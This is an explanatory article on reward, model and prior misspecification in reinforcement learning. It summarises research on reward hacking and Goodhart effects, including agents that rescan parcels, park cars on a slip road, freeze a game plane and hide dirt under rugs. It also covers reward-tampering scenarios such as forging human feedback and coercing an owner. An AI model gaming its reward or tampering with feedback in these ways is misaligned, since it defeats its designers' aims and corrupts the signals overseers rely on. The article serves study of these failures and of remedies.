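# Agents with wrong rewards, models and priors: how misspecification does harm and how learners can tolerate it

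## What designers give an agent and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes a series of actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to control robots, choose advertisements and train language models. The agent's designers decide what earns reward, and they build in assumptions about how the world responds to actions, what the agent does not yet know, and how people's behaviour reveals their wishes. Researchers call one of these inputs misspecified when it does not match the truth.

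Researchers study how misspecification leads to bad behaviour and whether an agent can behave acceptably despite it. The agent usually has no independent way to check its model or reward, and it relies on them to forecast and score the results of its plans.

### The decision problem

The standard mathematical description of a task, such as a robot carrying parcels around an office building, is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the robot's position, its battery charge, the parcels on board, whether the lift is running), a set of actions (drive, call the lift, hand over a parcel), transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The agent's representation of these probabilities is its transition model. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number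 to each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. Its return is the discounted reward it can expect to collect. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

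J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E denotes the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and the factor (1 − γ) rescales the sum into a weighted average of the reward per step. For a sense of scale, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, takes γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

We can also compute the return from the occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The return is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. Suppose the robot spends 20% of its discounted time handing over parcels, at 5 points, 5% bumping into people, at −10, and the rest driving about, at 0. Its return is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points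 out that the step from policy to occupancy does not involve the reward, and the step from occupancy to return is a weighted sum. This helps separate two kinds of error. A false transition model makes the robot mispredict where it will spend its time, while a false reward makes it misjudge the value of that time, even if its prediction is perfect.

A robot new to the building does not know how often the lift fails. A Bayesian agent handles this kind of uncertainty by assigning probabilities to hypotheses. The probabilities it starts with are its prior. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. These new probabilities are the posterior.

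*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines regret as the true reward the agent would have collected if it had known its environment and followed the best policy, minus the true reward it did collect. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the environments the agent might be facing.

### Four inputs and their errors

The designer of the parcel robot wants parcels to reach their recipients promptly and without anyone getting hurt. A score that captured exactly this would be the true reward, but the robot cannot observe it. Instead, it receives a proxy reward, such as one point for every barcode scan at a recipient's door. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers arrive at such proxies by picturing typical behaviour and choosing a score that tracks their aim within it. A traffic engineer might pick average vehicle speed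 because, among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Scans likewise go with deliveries among human couriers, but an agent that searches widely may discover that scanning one parcel forty times earns as many points as delivering forty parcels. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way that yields little true reward.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists several causes of such gaps besides carelessness. Designers do not fully know their own preferences, and bugs and limited time keep them from coding all the preferences they do know. The reward function also works from the agent's observations rather than directly from the state of the world, so it has to score a scan instead of the delivery itself. And the agent's actions may affect the scoring apparatus as well as the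 world it is supposed to score.

The transition model can be wrong while the reward is right. Suppose the designer penalizes collisions heavily but trains the robot in a simulator where the floors are always dry. When rain wets the lobby floor, the braking distance doubles. The robot picks a path that it predicts will clear everyone, but it can't stop in time and runs into someone.

A prior can be wrong in how it divides probability among the hypotheses. Going by the manufacturer's brochure, the designer puts 99% on the hypothesis that the lift fails on one call in ten and 1% on the hypothesis that it fails on one call in two. The building is old and the lift actually fails half the time, so the robot spends its first days waiting with a full load in front of a broken lift that it expected to work.

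The last input is a model that links human behaviour to human wishes, which the robot needs whenever it has to learn what people want by watching or asking them. Every morning the robot sees staff standing at the lift. If its model assumes that people linger where they like to be, it will infer that they like the lift lobby, and may start leaving parcels there. Everitt and colleagues give an abstract version of this mistake, in which a learner misreads a supervisor's action in some state as a wish to stay in that state. The staff value the lobby only as a means of getting somewhere else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small constructed example in which even slight confusion between what people value as a means and what they value as an end produces severe misalignment.

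Another failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the reward is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a failure in which the agent's capabilities carry over to new situations but its learned goal does not generalise as its designers wished.

### Wrong weight and missing truth

Only some of these errors shrink with experience, as a short calculation about the lift shows. The calculation assumes that the robot passes the lift on every trip and logs whether it is working, whichever route it then takes.

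The brochure prior gives odds of 99 to 1 against the true failure rate of 50%. A failure is five times as likely under the 50% hypothesis as under the 10% hypothesis, so each failure multiplies the odds in favour of 50% by 5. Each trip on which the lift works multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. After twenty trips with ten failures, the odds are about 276 to 1 in favour of 50%, so twenty observations were enough to correct a badly wrong prior.

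Now let the true rate be 30%, with the same two hypotheses and, to be generous, even odds at the start. Every ten trips with three failures multiply the odds in favour of 50% by 5³ × (5/9)⁷, which is about 2. After a hundred such trips the robot holds odds of roughly 1,260 to 1 for a failure rate that is false, and another hundred trips will only make it surer. Suppose the lift is the faster route as long as it fails on fewer than 40% of calls. The robot ought to use it, and will take the ramp instead for as long as it operates. (Had the break-even point been 60%, the same false posterior would have cost nothing. An error in belief does harm only where it changes a decision.)

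Realizability means that the true hypothesis is among those the agent can consider. A prior that gives the truth some positive probability has a "grain of truth", and only the first robot's prior had one. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) summarises a theorem that Berk proved in 1966: when the truth is missing, Bayesian beliefs converge on the closest available hypothesis, as the second robot's did. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis.

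*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity to define misspecification. For practical purposes, a set of models is misspecified if there is some action for which even the best model in the set has a KL divergence from the truth above zero. One such action is enough, so a robot's models can fit everything it does from day to day and still be misspecified because they are wrong about a service corridor it has never entered.

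An agent's models often lack the right structure rather than the right number. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* gives the example of someone who assumes that diet and sleep are independent causes of health when the two are correlated. Bayesian updating never reaches the correct model if every model it considers shares that assumption. The parcel robot would have the same problem if it treated lift failures as independent coin flips when real failures came in runs after each power cut. Adding more failure rates to its list would not help, because every entry would still assume independence.

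A grain of truth in the prior doesn't guarantee that the agent will correct its beliefs either, because it also has to keep getting relevant data. If the robot could learn the lift's condition only by calling the lift, and began almost certain that it was broken, it would take the ramp every time and never get evidence that could change that belief.

### Why experience does not expose a wrong reward

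A wrong transition model causes prediction errors that a learner can detect. If the robot predicts that it will stop within one metre but takes two, a learner can use the discrepancy even if it has no good hypothesis to explain it. A wrong reward function produces no such discrepancy. When the robot scans the same parcel a second time, the reward function gives it one point, as written, and the robot predicted that score correctly. Because the robot compares policies only by their score, more experience makes it better at earning points but gives it no evidence that the reward is wrong.

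Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect. In their setup, the true reward in each state lies between 0 and 1, and an unknown distortion converts it into the reward that the agent observes. For every such world there is another in which the true reward is 1 minus the original and the distortion compensates for the change. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If its policy collects a total true reward of g over t steps in one world, it collects t − g in the other.

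If the best policy collects a reward of 80 over 100 steps and the worst collects 10, a policy that collects 60 has a regret of 20. In the mirror world the best possible total is 90 and the same policy collects 40, so its regret is 50. For any policy the two regrets add up to 70, the gap between best and worst, so one of them is always at least 35. No agent can therefore push its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. The robot's observations fit two hypotheses equally well: that the shower reward is spurious, or that the shower reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is spurious.

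Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because it allows every conceivable distortion of the reward. Real designers know something about where their reward is reliable. Yet even after assuming that only a limited number of states had a corrupt reward, Everitt and colleagues showed that Bayesian agents which try to allow for the corruption may suffer nearly the maximum regret. Agents are helped by information that does not come through the reward for their current state, such as a demonstration or a story about how people behave. But the agent then has to infer people's wishes from their behaviour, so it relies on its model of how the two are related.

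### Everitt and Hutter's classification

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) dates the first formal treatment of agent alignment, the problem of getting an agent to act as its user intends, to a 2011 paper by Dewey. It lists Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report among the refinements. By 2018 researchers had many anecdotes about misbehaving agents, and Everitt and Hutter tried to sort them by cause.

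Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the expected absolute difference between the agent's utility and the designer's, with both put on a common scale. They show that the agent's value to its designer is at least the value it achieves by its own measure, minus the misalignment. This is only a lower bound, so a weak optimiser with a poor reward can still do useful work. They thought that most systems of the time were in this position, but expected this to end as agents came closer to fully optimising what they had been given.

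Their method is to draw a causal diagram linking the agent, the world and the designer, then ask whether each part could already be wrong or misleading and whether the agent's actions could change it. They apply it to three arrangements. In one, designers fix the reward function before launch. A self-driving car may then exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to register an arrival, or an agent that receives wireless updates may write its own update with a reward function that always gives the maximum reward. In another, a person gives reward by pressing a button, and a household robot may hold its owner's vinyl records hostage, breaking one whenever the reward falls short.

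In the third arrangement, a separate reward predictor keeps learning from human data while the agent runs. The agent might forge that data. For example, a program that manages a city could submit approvals of its own decisions through the residents' feedback page. The predictor may also have too few parameters to represent what people want, so it remains a poor approximation even after learning from a lot of genuine data. As before, the truth is missing from the set of hypotheses, which in this case are about the reward.

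Everitt and Hutter found several remedies for tampering, and in 2019 they replaced their report with a paper devoted to that subject. They offered no remedy for a misspecified reward function that nobody corrects after launch, and this was one of their main reasons for turning to designs that keep a human involved.

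## How optimising a flawed reward lowers true performance

A flawed reward can work well for a while, even if nobody corrects it. Early in training, the parcel robot raises its score mainly by delivering more parcels, and it discovers the trick of repeated scanning only later. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which grew out of a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart on monetary policy. The law is popularly stated as saying that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. It does not specify whether true performance has to fall or how far, which depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed and on what the agent gives up to exploit them.

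### Selecting for a score that contains error

Suppose that each policy's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A designer tries many policies and keeps one that scores 4. The true value and the error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the score, and the expected true value is only 2. A policy that scores 10 is still better, on average, than one that scores 4.

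We can also replace the normal error with a heavy-tailed one, which makes extreme values much more common. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. Its curve is bell-shaped, but the chance of an error above x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x. With this error, the expected true values are as follows.

| Proxy score of the chosen policy | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
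|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

When the error follows a Cauchy distribution, selecting mildly for high scores raises true value, but selecting strongly does not. About one in 300 policies has an error above 100, while a normally distributed true value anywhere near 100 practically never occurs. So a policy that scores 100 is almost certainly an ordinary policy with a huge error.

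*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both columns for a designer who accepts any policy whose proxy score is above a threshold. If the error has heavy tails and the true value has sufficiently lighter ones, the expected true value returns to its overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

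These results assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and sort the possible outcomes by what happens as the threshold rises. They speak of a benign effect when the proxy loses its correlation with the goal among the top scorers but the goal still climbs to its maximum, as in the column for normal error. The effect is weak when the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, as with Cauchy error, and strong when it sinks to its minimum. (If the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect.)

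Majka and El-Mhamdi obtain the strong effect in an example where large errors tend to accompany small true values. The goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0. With one choice of parameters, each doubling of an already high threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter. A lighter error tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so light tails do not protect the goal once it is linked to the error. The parcel robot has such a link, because rescanning takes time away from deliveries. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) locates the problem in outputs that were scarce in the grader's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

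### What the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that error and true value are linked whenever a proxy omits something that competes for resources with what it includes. In their model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. The designer wants more of every attribute, but a constraint prevents the agent from increasing them all at once.

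Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four. Because attention and screen space are finite, the sum of the squares of the four cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being. This uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49) and gives a utility of 16. Shifting attention towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and utility reaches its maximum of 20 at 5 units of everything. But the proxy is only 10 there, and it can still rise to 14.1 if the system increases revenue and engagement to 7.07 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. Utility is then also 14.1, which is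 lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the agent can raise the proxy by giving up some of any omitted attribute that remains. The harm depends on how low those attributes can go. The paper also gives two conditions under which true utility eventually drops below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns combined with rising opportunity costs are enough to satisfy the first condition. The result may not hold for a task without them.

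There are two possible remedies in the same model. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. Each gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, but this requires protecting attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the designer to keep rewriting the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the rewriting. If the agent may waste resources without limit, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

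### Nine flawed proxies in four environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often training agents on a flawed reward lowers their true performance. They used simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, along with the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, trained agents on the proxies, and measured the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe this study as the first peer-reviewed work, to their knowledge, to focus specifically on reward hacking.

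The nine proxies fall into three types. A misweighted proxy covers the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same aim. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period.

| Type of error | Proxies | How many lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Traffic: acceleration penalised too little; lane changes penalised too little. COVID-19: health cost penalised too little. Riverraid: smoothness of movement weighted too little | 1 of 4 (lane changes) |
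| Ontological | Traffic: speed in place of commuting time. COVID-19: political cost ignored. Riverraid: shooting penalised. Insulin: medical risk in place of cost | 3 of 4 (all but Riverraid) |
| Scope | Traffic: speed monitored only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

Nine cases are too few to rank the types of misspecification with any confidence. Still, it makes sense that wrong weights did less damage than wrong quantities, because an agent with the wrong weights still loses some reward when it neglects one of the designer's aims.

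Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the environment. Agents with larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In every harmful case except the insulin one, four of the five, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

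The clearest switch happened on a simulated motorway, where cars from a slip road join a main road full of human-like drivers. The agent controls the acceleration of some of the joining cars. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Agents with small networks merged and slightly slowed the traffic behind them. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The cars on the main road far outnumbered them and no longer had to brake, so the average speed went up. For example, if one of twenty cars travelling at 20 metres per second stops and the other nineteen speed up to 22, the average rises to 20.9, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute. The small networks had not found this policy, so the designer could not have predicted it from their results.

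In Riverraid the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues took the game score as the true reward and gave their agents a "pacifist" proxy, which rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting. Larger networks shot less but scored more, because they flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. Flying well raised both rewards, even though this proxy looks like a worse match for the true reward than speed is for commuting time. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on, which earned them a high pacifist reward for doing nothing.

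Some of these verdicts depend on how the researchers defined the true reward. In the insulin case, the proxy is the patient's medical risk and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall with emergency visits priced at 1,350 dollars and insulin at 0.32 dollars per unit. Many patients would prefer the lower risk despite the higher cost. The count of harmless proxies is also a little high, because it includes the misweighted Riverraid proxy. That proxy did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

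Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward does not reliably screen out bad proxies. In most of these environments the two were correlated, even where the agent went on to exploit the difference between them, and the correlation was weaker for trained agents than for beginners. Laidlaw and colleagues later based a definition of reward hacking on such correlations. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they tested failed on at least one task, where it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

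### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why true performance rises and then falls as the proxy is optimised. They treat the entries of a policy's occupancy measure as the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies fill a convex solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a policy that never randomises. Since return is a weighted sum of occupancies, a reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return measures how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions, and the angle between them is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

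Training moves the point roughly along the proxy's direction. While the point is inside the solid, the true reward also rises if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is below 90 degrees. Once the point hits a face, it can only slide along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and moving that way may lower the true reward.

Optimising a proxy can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. Suppose training is confined to a square with corners at (±1, ±1), the proxy is x + 0.2y and the true reward is x − 0.5y, so that their gradients are about 38 degrees apart. Training starts at (0, 0) and follows the proxy's gradient to the right-hand edge at (1, 0.2), which raises the true reward from 0 to 0.9. Moving up the edge to the corner (1, 1) then raises the proxy from 1.04 to 1.2 but lowers the true reward from 0.9 to 0.5.

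To see how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small decision problems of several kinds, drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 runs. This rate is weak evidence about proxies that people design, because it comes from random rewards in toy problems. But it does show that the effect can occur in a simple world and without an especially unlucky proxy.

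The proposed remedy is to stop training early. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the square, with θ = 38 degrees, the threshold is about 0.63. The proxy gains 1.02 per unit on the way to the edge and 0.2 per unit along it, so training stops at the edge and keeps the true reward of 0.9.

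The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ of the proxy might start to fall, even though most of the others would have kept rising. If the true reward in the square had been x + 0.5y, which is also within 38 degrees of the proxy, stopping at the edge would have yielded 1.1 instead of the 1.5 available at the corner. In the experiments, the average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The guarantee also fails if θ is too small, so a designer who cannot write down the true reward must still know how far the proxy might be from it.

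Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that some such limit is unavoidable for highly capable agents. They consider a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes and an agent that knows exactly how its world works. An agent that knows nothing about the world lacks the competence to do serious harm, but an expert agent that pursues an arbitrary goal rearranges the world in ways that nobody wanted. To keep the expert above a safety threshold, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and the agent can expect to bring about any given outcome with a probability of at most one in a million. Their formula then requires the proxy to carry at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward.

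The calculation assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences are much more regular, and Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption only by letting the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes and not at all between them. The bound therefore may not hold for a learner that generalises well. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information a proxy can carry, optimising some proxy by some amount does better than not optimising at all. This gives hope for limited optimisation, but the designer still needs a way to find that proxy and decide when to stop.

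### Whether a proxy can be safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues looked for a proxy that can be optimised without a stopping rule. They call a pair of rewards unhackable, relative to a set of policies, if the two rewards never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. Raising the proxy then never lowers the true reward. Two policies may still tie under one reward and differ under the other. Unhackable pairs are of no practical interest if both rewards rank all policies identically or if one reward gives every policy the same return.

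They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or leave it. No choice of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the owner's reward.

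The proxy loses this property if the robot can randomise. A policy of cleaning only the attic, with 90% probability, has an expected value of 0.9 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 to the owner, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. This is because, if two rewards point in different directions, then from any point inside the solid there is a small step that raises one and lowers the other. Since the step can be arbitrarily small, the theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies within some margin of the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies.

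Interesting unhackable pairs of rewards do exist when the list of policies is finite, because there are gaps between the policies. One can find such a pair by gradually turning the direction of the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently become tied. The new reward has then lost a distinction but has not reversed any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this theorem by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line, since otherwise turning the reward ties all the policies at once. The same paper proves a similar impossibility for errors in an agent's world model, but finds no matching guarantee for finite lists in that case.

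A hackable proxy can still be useful. Skalse and colleagues point out that their definition is strict, since a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find either policy. The pacifist proxy in Riverraid is hackable, as the frozen plane shows, but it still improved most agents' scores. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, so a designer who uses a proxy that differs from the true reward has to rely on limits to the available policies, limits to the search, or knowledge of where the search is likely to go.

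### Extra reward that does no harm

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. A parcel robot rewarded only at the recipient's door may wander for days before it earns anything, so its designer also gives it a small reward for getting closer. Reward shaping can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. Circling earns reward whenever an agent gains reward for approaching its goal and loses none for moving away.

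Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot have this effect. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For the parcel robot, Φ might be minus the distance to the door. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the additional reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The discounted sum of these additions along any path is

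[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

When we multiply out the brackets, the +γΦ(s₁) in the first cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on down the sum, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and the total is −Φ(s₀). That number depends only on where the robot started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note, the ranking of policies by return stays the same. In a task that ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) can differ between policies, so the potential must be zero in every final state.

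Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping is sure to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing further about the task. The benefit to the robot is faster learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimate of each action's value. Shaping of this kind influences which actions the agent tries first, and a poorly chosen potential slows learning without changing which policy is best.

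Potential-based shaping also leaves any flaw in the original reward in place. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used shaping to guide a cleaning agent towards dirt on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The proxy reward counted the squares that a sensor did not register as dirty, and the true reward counted the dirt that reached the bin. The trained agent hid two of the patches under rugs and scored 23 out of 24 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

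Osei then penalised the agent for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still on board. Osei also added demonstrations of honest cleaning to its training. The sensor score stayed at 23, and the agent delivered two of the four patches. In this small world the penalties exactly match the gap between proxy and true reward, but Osei could write them only because the ways to cheat the sensor were already known.

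## What a learner comes to believe when its prior or model class is wrong

An agent with a good reward can still behave badly if it has false beliefs about the effects of its actions. The harm depends on whether the truth has too little weight in the agent's prior or is missing from it. It also depends on what the agent does, because its actions determine what it observes.

### Too little weight on the truth

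A news website might show each new visitor a series of articles. Visitors differ in their tastes, and the site's prior is its estimate of how common each taste is. Many such systems use Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior at every step and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The learner therefore acts on a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 5% about 5% of the time, so it keeps trying actions other than the one that currently looks best.

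Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the correct one. They proved that the expected total rewards differ by at most

2H² · TV · B.

H is the horizon, the number of choices the learner makes for each visitor. TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 3% of visitors want only sport, and the site's prior gives this 2.9% and moves the other 0.1% to another taste, TV is 0.001. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. It is at most 1 if the site earns one point per click.

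The horizon H appears twice in the bound. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, at each step, the chance that a learner with a wrong prior chooses differently from one with the correct prior is on average at most 2 · TV. Over H steps, the chance that their histories diverge is therefore at most 2H · TV. Once they have diverged, the learner with the wrong prior may lose up to B on each of the H steps, for a total of at most BH. Multiplying this total by the chance of divergence gives the bound.

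With B = 1 and TV = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 clicks for a visitor who sees 10 articles (2% of the clicks available) and 20 clicks for one who sees 100 (20%). At 500 articles it reaches 500 clicks, which is every click available, so it no longer excludes any possible loss. The loss itself can grow this way. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which it is about a quarter of the bound, in problems with many more actions than steps.

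The guarantee also requires a learner whose choices change only a little when its posterior changes a little, as is true of Thompson sampling. It does not cover a learner that always picks a certain article if there is any chance that article is the best, because an arbitrarily small error in the prior can change everything that learner does.

Evidence can take a long time to outweigh a bad prior, so the common reassurance that a prior need only give the truth some probability holds only over long horizons. The parcel robot, whose prior about the lift came from a wrong brochure, needed about twenty trips to correct it. That delay matters little to a robot that makes thousands of trips. But a visitor who leaves after ten articles is gone before the site has learned anything useful, and the site starts from the same prior with the next visitor.

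*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Liu and Li in which total regret grows with the square root of T/ρ, where T is the number of steps and ρ is the prior probability of the truth. For a fixed ρ, the regret per step shrinks to zero as T grows. But dividing ρ by 100 multiplies the regret by ten, and a short task ends before the regret per step has shrunk much.

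Cai and colleagues also derive a bound that measures the error in the prior by KL divergence. It limits the extra regret per step to a constant that does not grow with the horizon, whereas the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues allows the loss per step to grow in proportion to the horizon. But KL divergence penalises omissions much more heavily than total variation distance does. Suppose 1% of visitors have a certain taste and the prior gives that taste a chance of one in a billion. The total variation distance is only about 0.01, but the KL divergence is about 0.15, and it becomes infinite if the prior gives the taste no chance. Cai and colleagues explain that the penalty may persist despite experience, because the learner rarely tries an action that its prior makes look hopeless.

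One remedy is to learn the prior from earlier tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated ten-step episodes in which a learner chose among six actions with correlated rewards. A learner that spent 5,000 episodes estimating the average rewards and their correlations then did about as well as one that had the true prior from the start. A learner that estimated the averages but assumed the rewards were uncorrelated levelled off at a much lower reward. The designer must therefore still choose a family of priors with the right structure. The method also requires future tasks to resemble past ones.

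### A prior that prevents its own correction

Even an unlimited horizon does not help an agent that stops collecting evidence about the alternatives. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed this for AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior gives some probability to every environment a computer program could simulate. In any such environment, AIXI's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment some probability. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior, so it explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward.

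Leike and Hutter start from any policy that a computer could carry out, however poor, such as always taking the ramp instead of the lift, and construct a prior that makes AIXI stick to it. They call this a dogmatic prior. Most of its weight goes to a world that looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure, which they call "hell". The remaining weight goes to AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments. As long as the agent follows the policy, the hell world and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight from one to the other.

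Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the hell world has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Its posterior probability then stays at 100/101, about 99%, however long the agent lives. Departing from the policy can yield reward only if the ordinary mixture is right, so its expected value is at most 1/101. A robot that averages 0.02 by taking the ramp will therefore never try the lift, even if the lift would earn it 0.9. It would depart from the policy only if it came to expect almost no reward from the ramp. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not include the agent's own mixture.

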